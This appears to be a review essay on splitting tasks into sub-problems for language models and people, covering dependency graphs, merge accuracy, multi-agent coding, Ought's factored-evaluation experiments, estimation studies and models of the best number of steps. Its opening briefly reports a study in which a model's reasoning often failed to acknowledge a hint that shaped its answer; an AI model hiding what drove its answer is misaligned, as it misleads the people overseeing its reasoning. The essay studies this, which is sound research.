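The model in this experiment is now very old, but the problems the experiment addressed remain. In *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint had influenced DeepSeek-R1's response, the reasoning did not acknowledge the hint about a quarter of the time. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) gives a separate reason to use fresh contexts. Models became less accurate when several tasks shared a prompt, even though they had solved each task three times out of three on its own, and running out of context did not explain the loss. The exceptions were two datasets whose tasks need little reasoning.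 Radhakrishnan and colleagues used one of them, StrategyQA, so their results may understate the benefit of separation.

### Execution over a dependency graph

If some sub-problems depend on others, a scheduler has to decide what to run when. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the model itself proposes the dependency graph. The model gives each sub-problem an identifier and puts that identifier in curly braces wherever another sub-problem needs the result.

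One of their examples takes the words Lucy, Abdou and Olivier, replaces each with its length plus one, reverses the list and returns the first two items. The model splits this into P-1, which finds the lengths plus one, and P-2, "Reverse the list: {P-1}". It then splits P-1 into a sub-problem for each word's length and another that adds one to the results. The scheduler expands the problem level by level until it reaches a sub-problem that depends on an unsolved one, which it handles first. The lengths are 4, 5 and 7, and adding one gives 5, 6 and 8. Inserting that list into P-2 gives 8, 6 and 5, and the last merge returns the first two items, 8 and 6.

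At each merge, the model receives the parent problem, the sub-problems and their solutions, and the prompt allows it to fix any mistakes. In one case, the model had left the words out of sub-problem P-1, so the reply to P-1 was a request for them, and P-2 had nothing to reverse. At the final merge, the model identified the error, ignored both replies and solved the original problem directly.

This repair works only if the model can solve the parent problem without help, which is least likely on the large problems that most need splitting. The model must also notice the fault, which is harder when a sub-solution contains a plausible wrong letter than when a list is missing. In another example, the task was to join the second letters of five names. One sub-solution gave "n" for Wanyue instead of "a", and the merge copied the wrong letter into the final answer.

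Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested the system with Llama 3 70B on 100 problems at each of several lengths. The competing methods made several attempts at each whole problem and let the model choose the most consistent answer, which kept the total computation similar. On the letter-joining task, splitting began to outperform these methods on lists of somewhere between 20 and 50 words when the prompts had examples of the same task, and between 10 and 20 words when the examples came from other tasks. On a task with dependencies, which replaces words with their lengths and reverses the list, splitting began to do better between 5 and 7 words.

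The system was also faster. With examples from other tasks in its prompts, it worked through the 90-word lists in 5.8 hours, against 21.3 hours for repeated chain of thought, but got only 11% of them right. With examples of letter-joining instead, it got 45% right. The tasks are artificial and a short program could do either of them, so these results are better evidence of how errors arise than of how useful the method would be on real work.

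### Is merging easier than solving?

Besta, Blach and colleagues claim in *Graph of Thoughts* (2023) that combining partial results is usually easier than solving a large problem from scratch. In their system, a person specifies the graph of operations in advance and the model, GPT-3.5, carries them out. To sort a list of digits, the model splits the list, sorts the pieces and merges them. Its usual mistake on long lists was to lose or add repeated digits.

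For 64 digits, the median number of errors was about 65% lower than with chain of thought. For 128 digits, it was about 62% lower than with Tree of Thoughts, which explores alternative attempts but does not merge them, and the cost was over 31% lower. For 32 digits, there was hardly any gain over one version of Tree of Thoughts. The advantage grew with the size of the problem, as one would expect if merging is the easier job. However, the system also generated several candidates at a step and kept the best. Besta and colleagues credit this with part of the improvement, and they did not measure the effect of merging by itself.

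Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues did, and they also worked out how easy merging has to be. Leaving repairs aside, the chance of solving a problem by splitting it into w parts is

s × m × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_w,

where s is the chance of splitting correctly, m the chance of merging correctly, and each p the chance of solving one part. No p can exceed 1, so the product cannot exceed s × m. Splitting can therefore help only if s × m is greater than the chance of solving the whole problem directly.

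That condition is necessary but not enough. For 20-word lists, with examples from other tasks, splitting was always correct, merging was 96% accurate, and solving a part was 92% accurate. With four parts, the chance of solving the whole list correctly is 0.96 × 0.92⁴, or about 69%. A model that solves the whole list directly 75% of the time would be more accurate without splitting, even though each merge is much easier than the whole problem.

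Merging also became harder as the lists grew. Merging accuracy fell from 96% for 5 words to 81% for 90, while accuracy on the parts fell only from 97% to 90%, so merging was the least reliable step on the longest lists. It was still easier than solving the whole problem, as Besta and colleagues claimed, but it was not always easier than solving a part. Examples of the right task raised merging accuracy on the longest lists to 94%, which suggests that much of the difficulty came from not being shown how to merge.

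Many tasks lack the simple merging rules that sorting and letter-joining have. Xu and colleagues separate the possible causes of lost points by comparing scores at different stages. In an invented example, a perfect answer scores 100, perfect parts with an ideal merger score 90, perfect parts with the actual merger score 72, and the actual parts with the actual merger score 68. Splitting the text loses the first 10 points, merging loses the next 18, and mistakes on the parts lose the last 4, so a better merger can recover only 18.

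In the experiments, which used texts of up to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), splitting helped with summarizing, answering questions and finding numbers. It hurt when the task was to infer a character from dialogue, because the clues were spread across the pieces. Better instructions from the planning model improved the merged results on two tasks. In the second-smallest-number case, though, the improvement comes partly from changing what the parts return and partly from the merge, so the first two losses are harder to separate than the formula implies.

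Work on other tasks also suggests that merging can be hard. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), models searched for evidence in several rounds to answer scientific questions. On average, 87.3% of the wrong answers came after the search had found the correct evidence. That figure covers only wrong answers, so it is not the failure rate of the final step. The models also had to pick the evidence out from other material. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) offers a possible explanation for trouble with merging. A merge takes several earlier results as input, and a model trained on single steps may rarely have seen such combinations.

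### Measuring splitting and combining separately

Xu and Wang (2025), in *Investigating the (De)Composition Capabilities of Large Language Models in Natural-to-Formal Language Conversion*, designed the DEDC test to measure decomposition and composition separately. The model must translate questions about tables into a small artificial language with ten functions. For example, to find the items that cost more this year than last year's tenth-highest cost, the model must use one function to find the tenth-highest value and pass the result to another that filters the items. The functions have uninformative names such as f0 and f3.

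Each of the 323 questions requires four function calls. In the harder condition, the model sees three worked examples that together use all the functions it needs, and has to infer what each function does. Xu and Wang call this inference decomposition, which is different from planning sub-tasks. In the easier condition, the model also sees a simple example of each function by itself, so in principle it only has to combine them. The error rate in the easier condition measures weakness in combining functions, and the additional errors in the harder condition measure weakness in decomposition.

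| Model | Errors when combining only | Extra errors when it must also split |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2% | 7.7% |
| Mistral Large | 4.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 9.3% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek 2.5 | 13.3% | 18.0% |

Splitting hurt all five models' performance more than combining did, which fits the view that combining is easier. But the easier condition gives the model more examples as well as clearer ones, and the extra examples may explain some of the difference. A solution with four function calls is also short by the standards of current agents.

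The most common error in both conditions was choosing the wrong function. Models also left out part of the question or referred to intermediate results that did not exist. They did worse on both abilities when the required arrangement of functions differed from those in the examples, and much worse when the names were misleading, such as "bottom_k" for a function that returns the top items. Under one set of misleading names, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in the harder condition fell from 91.0% to 57.3%. It still reached 95.4% when given separate examples of each function, so a clear statement of what each part does prevented most of the confusion in combining them.

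### Common faults

Parts can each be correct but rest on incompatible assumptions. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) illustrates this with a shop's price database. One agent speeds up the program by keeping copies of prices, and makes the existing update function delete a copy when its price changes. Another agent, working at the same time, adds a bulk update that writes straight to the database without deleting the copies. Each change passes its tests. After the changes are merged, the database lists an item at 80 but the shop still shows the old price of 100.

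Xia and colleagues built tasks around 12 functions from Django, a web framework, and changed each function while an agent was writing code that used it. The agent's code merged with the change without a textual conflict, but the combined code failed in 97% of runs. A short, accurate message about the change fixed 82% of the runs. The researchers designed these tasks to provoke the failure. In 834 runs on pairs of changes from Django's history, only one failed this way, probably because human developers had already made the changes compatible.

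Messages between agents do not always help. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), pairs of agents worked in parallel on tasks that required contradictory edits. In 58% of the failures, each agent's half passed its own tests, but no combination of the halves passed the joint tests. Some pairs agreed on a correct design but still failed, for instance because each agent left the merging to the other.

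Lost context and mismatched formats often occur together. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues' scheduler detects a dependency only if the model writes it in the right syntax. Otherwise it sends out "Reverse the list:" with no list. They also had to put spaces between the letters in the joining task, because a model may split an unbroken run of letters into different units when the run is passed to the next step. Fixed formats and complete instructions for each part prevent many of these faults, but they make prompts longer.

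Sometimes the main agent never reassembles the parts. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes a run in which Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, it divided 22 commands among 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them, assuming they had two hours. Two reported back before time ran out. The main agent never integrated or tested the work, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

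The model can also ignore the partial answers when it produces the final one. To guard against this, the instructions in *Recursive Language Models* (2025) have the model verify each partial answer before passing it on, then assemble the final answer by looking up the verified values, without recalculating anything. This makes the final answer easy to trace back to its parts, but the model can no longer correct errors in the last step that the checks missed. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues allow such corrections, so a correct final answer in their system does not show that the sub-solutions were correct or that the model used them.

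## Does splitting a question make the answer more accurate?

Splitting tends to help when a person or model is weak on the whole question but fairly good at the parts. It does little, or some harm, when they can already answer the whole question. The evidence comes from very different experiments, some on people and some on models, and several of them changed other things besides the splitting.

### Ought's experiments with people

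Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, wanted AI to help with open-ended questions, such as which career to pursue. The models of 2019 could not reason about such questions, so Ought tested its ideas on people. In its early experiments, called factored generation, a participant broke a task into easier ones, passed them to other people, and used their answers to complete the original task. In March 2019 Ought switched to factored evaluation, in which participants split up the work of judging an answer instead of producing one. If the task was to list the nouns in a sentence, for example, a participant would now decide whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer.

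Ought switched away from factored generation partly because it needed extremely large trees of work for any task complex enough to be interesting. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. If an expert or a trained model can already give good answers, nobody needs to rebuild that ability from small pieces. Ought was also thinking about how to train future models. A judgement that one answer is better than another can serve as a reward, whereas a demonstration of a good answer doesn't show how bad a different answer is.

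The trees grew large in factored evaluation too. In one set-up, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide which of two experts was telling the truth about a music review and which was trying to mislead. The judge could ask them up to six questions, but each question produced another pair of answers for a new judge to assess in the same way. One tree reached 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and after more than two months its root question was still unanswered.

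In January 2020 Ought reported an experiment with much smaller trees. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and built an argument for the claim from quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Judges then estimated how likely each step was to be valid, without seeing the review or the other steps. A claim counted as true only if every step in its argument passed.

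At depth 0, the judges saw only the claim, and their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. At depth 1, they also saw the quotations. At depth 2, some judges checked whether quotations supported a sub-claim, and others checked whether the sub-claims supported the main claim. Accuracy rose from 55% at depth 0 to 65% at depth 1 and 69% at depth 2.

Most of that gain came between depths 0 and 1. It shows only that quotations help, because the judges at depth 0 had no evidence and an argument at depth 1 has a single step. Comparing depths 1 and 2 tests splitting, and judges reached 33 correct verdicts at depth 1 and 34 at depth 2. Ought acknowledges that its results don't show whether the two depths differ.

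The accuracy figures are also optimistic, because Ought chose the rules for combining the judges' estimates separately for each depth, after seeing the results. Three other rules gave 67%, 59% and 55%. The choice of rule mattered this much because judges disagreed widely about the same step, even though the arguments had only one to five steps.

Splitting itself caused some of the mistakes. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The review made clear that they were older (one was a college graduate), but no short quotation could show this. Under one of the rules, judges accepted nine false claims and had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them.

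Evans (2020) reported the findings on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. A reader, Wei Dai, later commented that the experiments did not seem very conclusive and that no further update had appeared.

### Training as a substitute for splitting

Experiments on early language models found that a modest amount of training could replace ready-made sub-questions. In *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?*, Wei, Lawrie and colleagues (2022) tested models that answer questions about a given passage. They took sub-questions from the collection by Wolfson and colleagues and compared a model that answered them in order, with no training on the dataset, with the same model trained on whole questions.

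With little training data, splitting the question was more accurate by several percentage points. The model trained on whole questions overtook the splitting approach after 100 to 250 examples in one case and 250 to 500 in another. When Wei and colleagues trained both kinds of model on all the data, most ways of splitting made no difference. Answering the sub-questions one at a time was less accurate, which they attribute to a training method that could correct only the last step.

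Of 50 errors examined from the untrained model's step-by-step answers, 40% involved an earlier mistake that had carried forward. Asked whether Deerhunter and Nine Lashes are both American Christian rock bands, the model wrongly said yes for Deerhunter, so its final answer was wrong too. Another 42% came from faults in the dataset, such as a missing alternative name. Excluding those, mistakes that carried forward account for more than two thirds of the errors.

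These models are now outdated, and few people would train a model on one set of questions before asking it something. But later findings are similar, because current models have already had far more training in multi-step reasoning than a few hundred examples.

### Accuracy and cost

In *Select-Then-Decompose*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured both the cost and benefits of splitting by running six methods on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The table shows the results on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and on a writing task in which the model must write a story that includes the answers to five trivia questions. The writing score is the percentage of those answers that appear in the story.

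| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens | Calls | Story score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 33.1% | 106 | 1 | 47.0 | 497 |
| Chain of thought | 93.2% | 396 | 1 | 49.8 | 591 |
| Plan-and-solve (plan and solve in one call) | 92.7% | 468 | 1 | 49.2 | 740 |
| ReAct (choose and carry out one step at a time) | 91.7% | 2,700 | 6.8 | 62.0 | 3,552 |
| Plan-and-execute (one call to plan, then one per step) | 92.3% | 2,443 | 5.1 | 62.8 | 8,630 |
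| Plan-and-execute with a dependency graph | 90.7% | 1,943 | 4.1 | 64.6 | 3,432 |

On the arithmetic problems, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by 60 points, and spreading the work over several calls didn't raise it further. Plan-and-execute used about six times as many tokens as chain of thought and was slightly less accurate. On harder mathematics problems, it was 1.4 points more accurate than chain of thought but used nearly 12 times as many tokens.

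The story task had the opposite pattern. Chain of thought hardly helped, while methods that used several calls scored 12 to 15 points higher than chain of thought. A likely reason is that a separate call lets the model work out a trivia answer before fitting it into a story. How the task was split also mattered. With ten trivia questions instead of five, plan-and-execute scored 64.1 with a dependency graph but only 54.2 without one.

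Liu and colleagues therefore proposed a rule for choosing a method for each task. The model first considers whether the task has clear logical steps, whether it will need repeated attempts, and whether it involves gathering varied information. It then picks one of the six methods and produces an answer. In a separate call, the model rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1. If the rating is below 0.7, the model tries another method.

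The rule was better at avoiding unnecessary splits than at identifying useful ones. It worked well on GSM8K, reaching 93.6% accuracy with 517 tokens. About 85% of the final answers across the benchmarks came from single-call methods, which kept token use low. But it scored 59.2 on the story task, below all three methods that use several calls, and 55.7 with ten trivia questions.

### Supplied splits and stronger models

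Splitting can fail because the plan is bad or because the model carries out a good plan badly. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked every decomposition by hand to rule out bad plans. Nine models answered 1,433 factual questions from memory. One question was "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital?" Its sub-questions covered the founding members, their capitals, and which of those cities is farthest north.

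Each model answered in three setups: the question alone, all the sub-questions in one prompt, and one sub-question per call without the original question. The table gives simple averages over the six datasets for six of the models.

| Model | Accuracy on the whole question | Change with all sub-questions in one prompt | Change with one sub-question per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.9% | +9.9 | +7.2 |
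| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.1% | +11.0 | +12.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9% | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 | −3.7 |

Splitting the question made the weaker models much more accurate, but the stronger ones gained nothing or lost accuracy. Part of the gain in the third column may come from worked examples, which accompanied the sub-questions but not the whole question. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have already learned to do the reasoning that a decomposition spells out. Newer models have since replaced all three and presumably need the help even less.

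Splitting a question may also make stronger models less accurate because they sometimes reach the correct answer by a shortcut. A model might associate the right country with "northernmost capital" without being able to list the founding members. It would then answer the whole question correctly but get the sub-question about founding members wrong.

Splitting a question is useful as a check even when it doesn't improve the answer. The direct answer is more likely to be wrong when the split answer disagrees with it. On one dataset, checking for disagreement caught 90% of Llama 3.3 70B's wrong direct answers, while asking the model whether it was sure caught 37%. The check used more than five times as many tokens as a direct answer, and it misses errors when both methods give the same wrong answer.

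### Splits that models make themselves

Outside an experiment, a model usually has to write its own sub-questions. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared giving a model a plan written for the problem with telling it to break the problem down. The test used 38 problems that Qwen3-8B had failed, all from AIME, a US school mathematics competition. The model had eight more attempts at each problem under each condition.

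With no help, the model solved 2 of the 38 problems. It solved 5 when told to split each problem itself, and also 5 when given a plan for a different problem. With the right plan, it solved 17. On a larger set of 354 problems, another model solved 96 with no help, 96 when it split the problems itself and 123 with the right plan.

A stronger model, GPT-5.4, wrote the plans with access to the reference solutions. The plans therefore contain hints about the solutions, which makes the experiment better evidence that a good plan helps than that splitting helps. Qwen3-8B also ran with its reasoning mode off, so the AIME result may not apply to models that plan at length before they answer.

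*Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a model to split questions about images by asking itself sub-questions. Of 500 questions, the trained model correctly answered 69 that the original model had got wrong, but missed 42 that the original had got right. That is a net gain of about five percentage points, though some of it may come from the training rather than the splitting.

Accuracy rose most on counting and identifying materials, and fell on simple questions about colours, activities and positions. Some sub-questions only reworded the original. For example, "What sport are they playing?" became "What activity are the people doing?" In many of the failures, a sub-answer contained the right idea, but the model's final answer expressed it with a word that the marking did not accept.

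### Information lost between steps

Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that fresh contexts lowered accuracy, but they had changed both the number of calls and what each call could see. To separate these effects, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) kept the steps the same in *The Decomposition Tax* and changed only whether later steps could see the original problem. In their main test, the first of four steps lists the quantities in a mathematics problem and what has to be found. Each later step works from the previous step's output. The table shows accuracy on 200 problems from MATH-500.

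| Model | Split, original problem hidden | Split, original problem visible | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

Showing the original problem again recovered most of the lost accuracy, but a single call was still more accurate for all four models. The longer prompt did not explain the recovery. On another set of problems, Bu and colleagues replaced nearly every word of the original problem with blanks, and accuracy did not improve.

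A list of quantities can leave out how they are related. If a problem says that Ann has 12 apples, three times as many as Ben, the list might record "12" and "3" but omit that Ben has fewer. In a three-step version, telling Gemma 3 12B to keep every stated relationship cut the loss from 36.5 points to 7.0.

If only one later step can see the original problem, it should be the step after the one that loses information. In a pipeline whose second step condensed the problem, showing the original to the third step recovered 23.5 points of accuracy for Gemma 3 12B. Showing it to the second step instead left accuracy 2.5 points lower than not showing it to any later step. These pipelines are deliberately simple, so the results show the risk of careless splitting but don't estimate how much accuracy a well-designed split would lose.

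Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues' formula gives a necessary condition for splitting to help. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a sufficient one: the error rates from the parts and from combining them add up to less than the error rate on the whole question. This fits the pattern in Madhwal and colleagues' results, since a stronger model makes fewer errors when it answers the whole question directly, which leaves fewer for splitting to remove.

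The rule for combining the parts can also be wrong. One of Shin and colleagues' tasks splits long additions into blocks and joins the results. To add 1160 and 2245, the model adds 11 and 22 to get 33, and 60 and 45 to get 105. Both sums are correct, but joining them gives 33105 instead of 3405 because the method doesn't carry the 1.

### Human estimates and forecasts

Researchers tested splitting questions on people long before language models existed. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) gave 151 students questions such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. Half estimated the total directly. The others estimated the population, the share who smoked, how much they smoked and so on, and the researchers calculated the total from their answers.

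Split estimates were less accurate than direct ones in only one of 13 comparisons, and splitting helped most on the hardest questions. On the tobacco question, 64% of direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of split estimates. The researchers wrote the decompositions for these comparisons. In a small follow-up, 11 students who wrote their own decompositions did worse than 11 who were given one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

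*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) later found clearer limits to the benefit of splitting. The experiment tested 280 people on ten quantities. The table shows the typical error for seven of them, where 10 means that an estimate was ten times too high or too low. All the quantities are for the United States except the world wheat harvest.

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Split estimate |
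|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat per year | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Number of presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |

Splitting improved five of the six estimates of numbers in the millions or billions, which people find hard to picture, but worsened three of the four estimates of small numbers. When people estimated the number of Argentine immigrants, they were as uncertain about each part as about the total, so splitting multiplied their errors. Even modest errors compound if they are in the same direction. For example, multiplying two parts that are each 20% too high gives a total that is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44).

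Forecasters often estimate probabilities the same way, by listing the conditions an event requires and multiplying their chances. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post, argues that nobody has properly tested whether this works. It draws on a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found few comparisons between split and ordinary forecasts. Most of the successes in the review involved splitting sales figures and other series into components such as trend and season, rather than multiplying the chances of conditions. Lawrence and colleagues also warn that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if the extra judgements tire people.

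Critics of multiplying probabilities argue that it reliably makes events look too unlikely. Suppose an event needs five conditions and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance. Multiplying these gives the event a 33% chance. If each condition is really 90% likely once the earlier ones have occurred, the event's true probability is 59%.

A more recent forecasting experiment with AI models gives weak support for splitting. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* reports a 2026 test that added three to five researched sub-questions to each of 500 forecasting questions. Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, improved from 0.141 to 0.132 (lower is better), but the margins of error overlap. The improvement may come from better information, because the sub-questions also brought extra research, most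 of it done two days later than the original research. The model also received the sub-answers as background, so it didn't have to multiply them.

One person replied to the forum post that the value of splitting depends on the question. Splitting helps with some estimates, such as the mass of the Earth, but not with others. Every decomposition also ends in parts that someone has to estimate whole. MacGregor and Armstrong advise first finding out how uncertain people are about the total. If they are very uncertain, splitting may help, especially if the parts don't involve huge, unfamiliar numbers. Otherwise, they should estimate the total directly.

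## Is there a best number of steps?

Splitting a question into more steps may not improve the results, even where some splitting helps. Each extra step leaves less work for the others but adds another place to fail. Whether there is a best number of steps depends on how quickly the steps get easier as they get smaller.

### The product rule

If n independent steps each succeed with probability p, they all succeed with probability pⁿ. A model that gets 99% of steps right will complete 100 steps in a row about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Long runs can fail more often than a constant risk per step predicts, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) suggests this is partly because agents rarely notice and undo an early mistake.

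If p is fixed, the rule implies that it's best to use as few steps as possible. But smaller steps are usually easier, so p should rise with n.

### When smaller steps are easier

Suppose a model succeeds on each of n equal steps with probability e^(−(a/n² + c)), where e is about 2.718. This formula is an illustration and does not come from data. Call a/n² + c the risk of a step. A small risk is nearly equal to the step's chance of failure, and the risks of successive steps add up. Here a is the difficulty of the whole task, and c is a fixed risk at each hand-over, such as the risk of losing a detail.

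The total risk over n steps is

n × (a/n² + c) = a/n + cn.

As n grows, the difficulty term, a/n, falls and the hand-over term, cn, rises. Their total is lowest where they are equal, at n = √(a/c). With a = 1 and c = 0.01, the best number of steps is 10.

| Steps | Risk from difficulty | Risk from hand-overs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 78% |
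| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 82% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 78% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 36% |

The curve is fairly flat near its peak. Using half or twice the best number of steps is only about four percentage points worse, so a rough estimate would be good enough.

The best number of steps is above 1 only because the difficulty of a step falls with the square of n. If it fell as a/n, the total risk would be a + cn, and splitting would never help. Success would fall from 36% with one step to 33% with ten and 14% with 100. Splitting helps only if halving a step cuts its risk by more than half, and by enough to offset the risk of the extra hand-over.

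### Long contexts and the cost of handing over

Half a step might carry less than half the risk because models become less reliable as their context fills up. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models this effect with an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time, adding 400 tokens to its context with each one. The paper assumes that the agent fails on about 1% of transactions at the start, 5% by the 22nd and 19% by the 100th. Since each step is riskier than the one before, the extra risk grows roughly with the square of the run's length. Cutting the run in half therefore leaves each half with about a quarter of the extra risk, which is the a/n² pattern.

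A fresh agent avoids the long context, but it has to work from a summary written by the previous agent. If each hand-over adds a risk h, and each further step in the same context raises the risk per step by g, then on a long task each agent should handle about

√(2h/g)

steps. In the ledger example, h is 0.02 and g is 0.002, so the answer is between four and five. For a ledger of 100 transactions, Anchan and Sen's formula gives one agent almost no chance of finishing without an error. A hundred agents with one transaction each would succeed about 5% of the time, and 20 agents with five each about 16%.

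If a long context did no harm, g would be zero and a single agent would always do at least as well as several. Other researchers have proved this, but Anchan and Sen point out that the proofs assume an agent can use a long context perfectly. They think such differences in assumptions explain much of the disagreement about whether teams of agents are worthwhile.

They also tested their model on a real ledger task. They used single-agent and hand-over runs to measure how errors grew with context and how much a hand-over hurt performance, then predicted that agents with five steps each would start to beat a single agent at 10 transactions. The split system won at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They didn't test fewer than 20 transactions, so the crossover at 10 remains a prediction.

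*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) varied only the number of workers (separately prompted copies of a model) sharing a task, and kept the model, tools and checks the same. The task was to work out the value added tax on 40 invented transactions, most of them across borders, which takes five linked decisions. One worker making all five decisions was right 72% of the time. Accuracy was 83% with either two or three workers, and 77% with five workers making one decision each.

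Accuracy therefore rose and then fell, but the best version's lead over five workers did not meet the standard Santos had set in advance, so the drop may be chance. The errors did shift as the trade-off predicts. Workers with many decisions tended to make their first mistake in deciding which country's tax applied, while the five single-decision workers tended to go wrong at the last decision, which depends on all the others. When Santos inserted a plausible but false record into the process, it harmed the most finely divided versions most.

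### Reasoning as a series of choices

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, derive a best number of steps differently. They treat answering a question as choosing one of N possible answers. A model can choose directly, or it can narrow the field through a series of smaller choices, as in a game of twenty questions. The possible series form a tree. Its degree is the number of options at each choice, and its depth is the number of successive choices.

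The analysis starts with an upper limit on the error in a single choice. For m options, the limit is proportional to m^(2/d), where d is roughly the number of independent ways the inputs vary. The errors in a series of choices add up, while the numbers of options multiply to give N. A sum is usually much smaller than a product, so a series of choices usually has a lower limit than one big choice.

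If d is 2, the limit is simply proportional to m. With 64 possible answers, it changes with depth as follows.

| Choices in a row | Options at each choice | Limit on the error (relative units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 17 |

The fractions are effective numbers of options. In the last row, for example, the model makes 12 two-way choices, so 4,096 routes lead to the same 64 answers. Each choice narrows down the answers only as much as a choice among 1.4 options would. Nadgir and colleagues use this to represent a model that "thinks" for longer than the task requires.

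It is best for every choice to have the same number of options. Choosing among 32 options and then between 2 gives a limit of 34, compared with 16 for two choices among 8. The best number of options at each choice is e^(d/2), and the best number of choices is (2/d) × ln N. In the example, these are about 2.7 options and 4.2 choices.

The best number of options is also the critical threshold. If the choices in a task have fewer options than this, longer reasoning raises the limit on the error, as it does between the last two rows of the table. If they have more, longer reasoning lowers the limit until the effective number of options falls to the threshold, after which further reasoning raises the limit again.

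The result assumes that each question has one correct answer, that the training data cover the possible answers evenly, and that inputs with the same answer lie close together. It also assumes that the value of d and the amount of training data are the same at every choice. Finally, it assumes that the model can already identify plausible next steps, so the theory suits mathematics better than creative writing.

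The formula gives a limit on the error, and the actual error may not be lowest at the depth where that limit is lowest. The formula is also least convincing for long reasoning. A choice with only one option cannot go wrong, but the formula still adds one unit for it, and these added units are why extra steps eventually become harmful in the formula.

Experiments with small models trained on artificial logic puzzles supported the threshold. Extra depth hurt when each choice had few options and helped when it had many. Nadgir and colleagues also used prompts to get shorter or longer reasoning from two ordinary language models on mathematics problems. Errors were mostly lowest at medium lengths, though the hardest group of AIME problems had no clear best length. The prompts for longer reasoning also included instructions to explain and check the work, so length was not the only thing that changed.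 Nadgir and colleagues say these results are not definitive, and that the best degree is hard to calculate for a real task.

### Accuracy and the length of reasoning

In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) controlled the size of the steps more directly. They trained small models to add up strings of numbers with a set number of additions per step. A model can work out 1+2+3+4+5+6+7 in six steps of one addition or two steps of three. The model writes out the rest of the sum at each step, so each extra step adds a chance of a copying error.

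Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of steps increased, and longer sums took more steps to reach peak accuracy. On sums with 24 additions, one model was right 96% of the time with 5 steps, 94% with 8, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24.

Wu and colleagues explain this with a formula for accuracy:

A = α × [(1 − T/C) × (1 − T/(NM))]^N.

Here T is the number of additions, N the number of steps, and M the most additions the model can do in one step. T/C is the chance of setting up a step wrongly, where C is the longest sum the model has trained for, and α is a constant.

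The chance of a wrong answer at each step, T/(NM), falls only in proportion to the number of steps, N. Splitting can still help, unlike in the similar case where it never does, because here the chance of failure itself is divided by N. If a model would fail a task half the time, splitting it into two steps with a 25% chance of failure each raises the chance of success from 50% to 0.75², or 56%. If each step also has a 2% chance of being set up wrongly, the chance of success is 49% with one step, 54% with three and 49% with ten, so the best number of steps gains only five percentage points.

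In this formula, the best number of steps rises with the length of the sum and falls as the model improves. A model that can do twice as many additions at once needs half as many steps.

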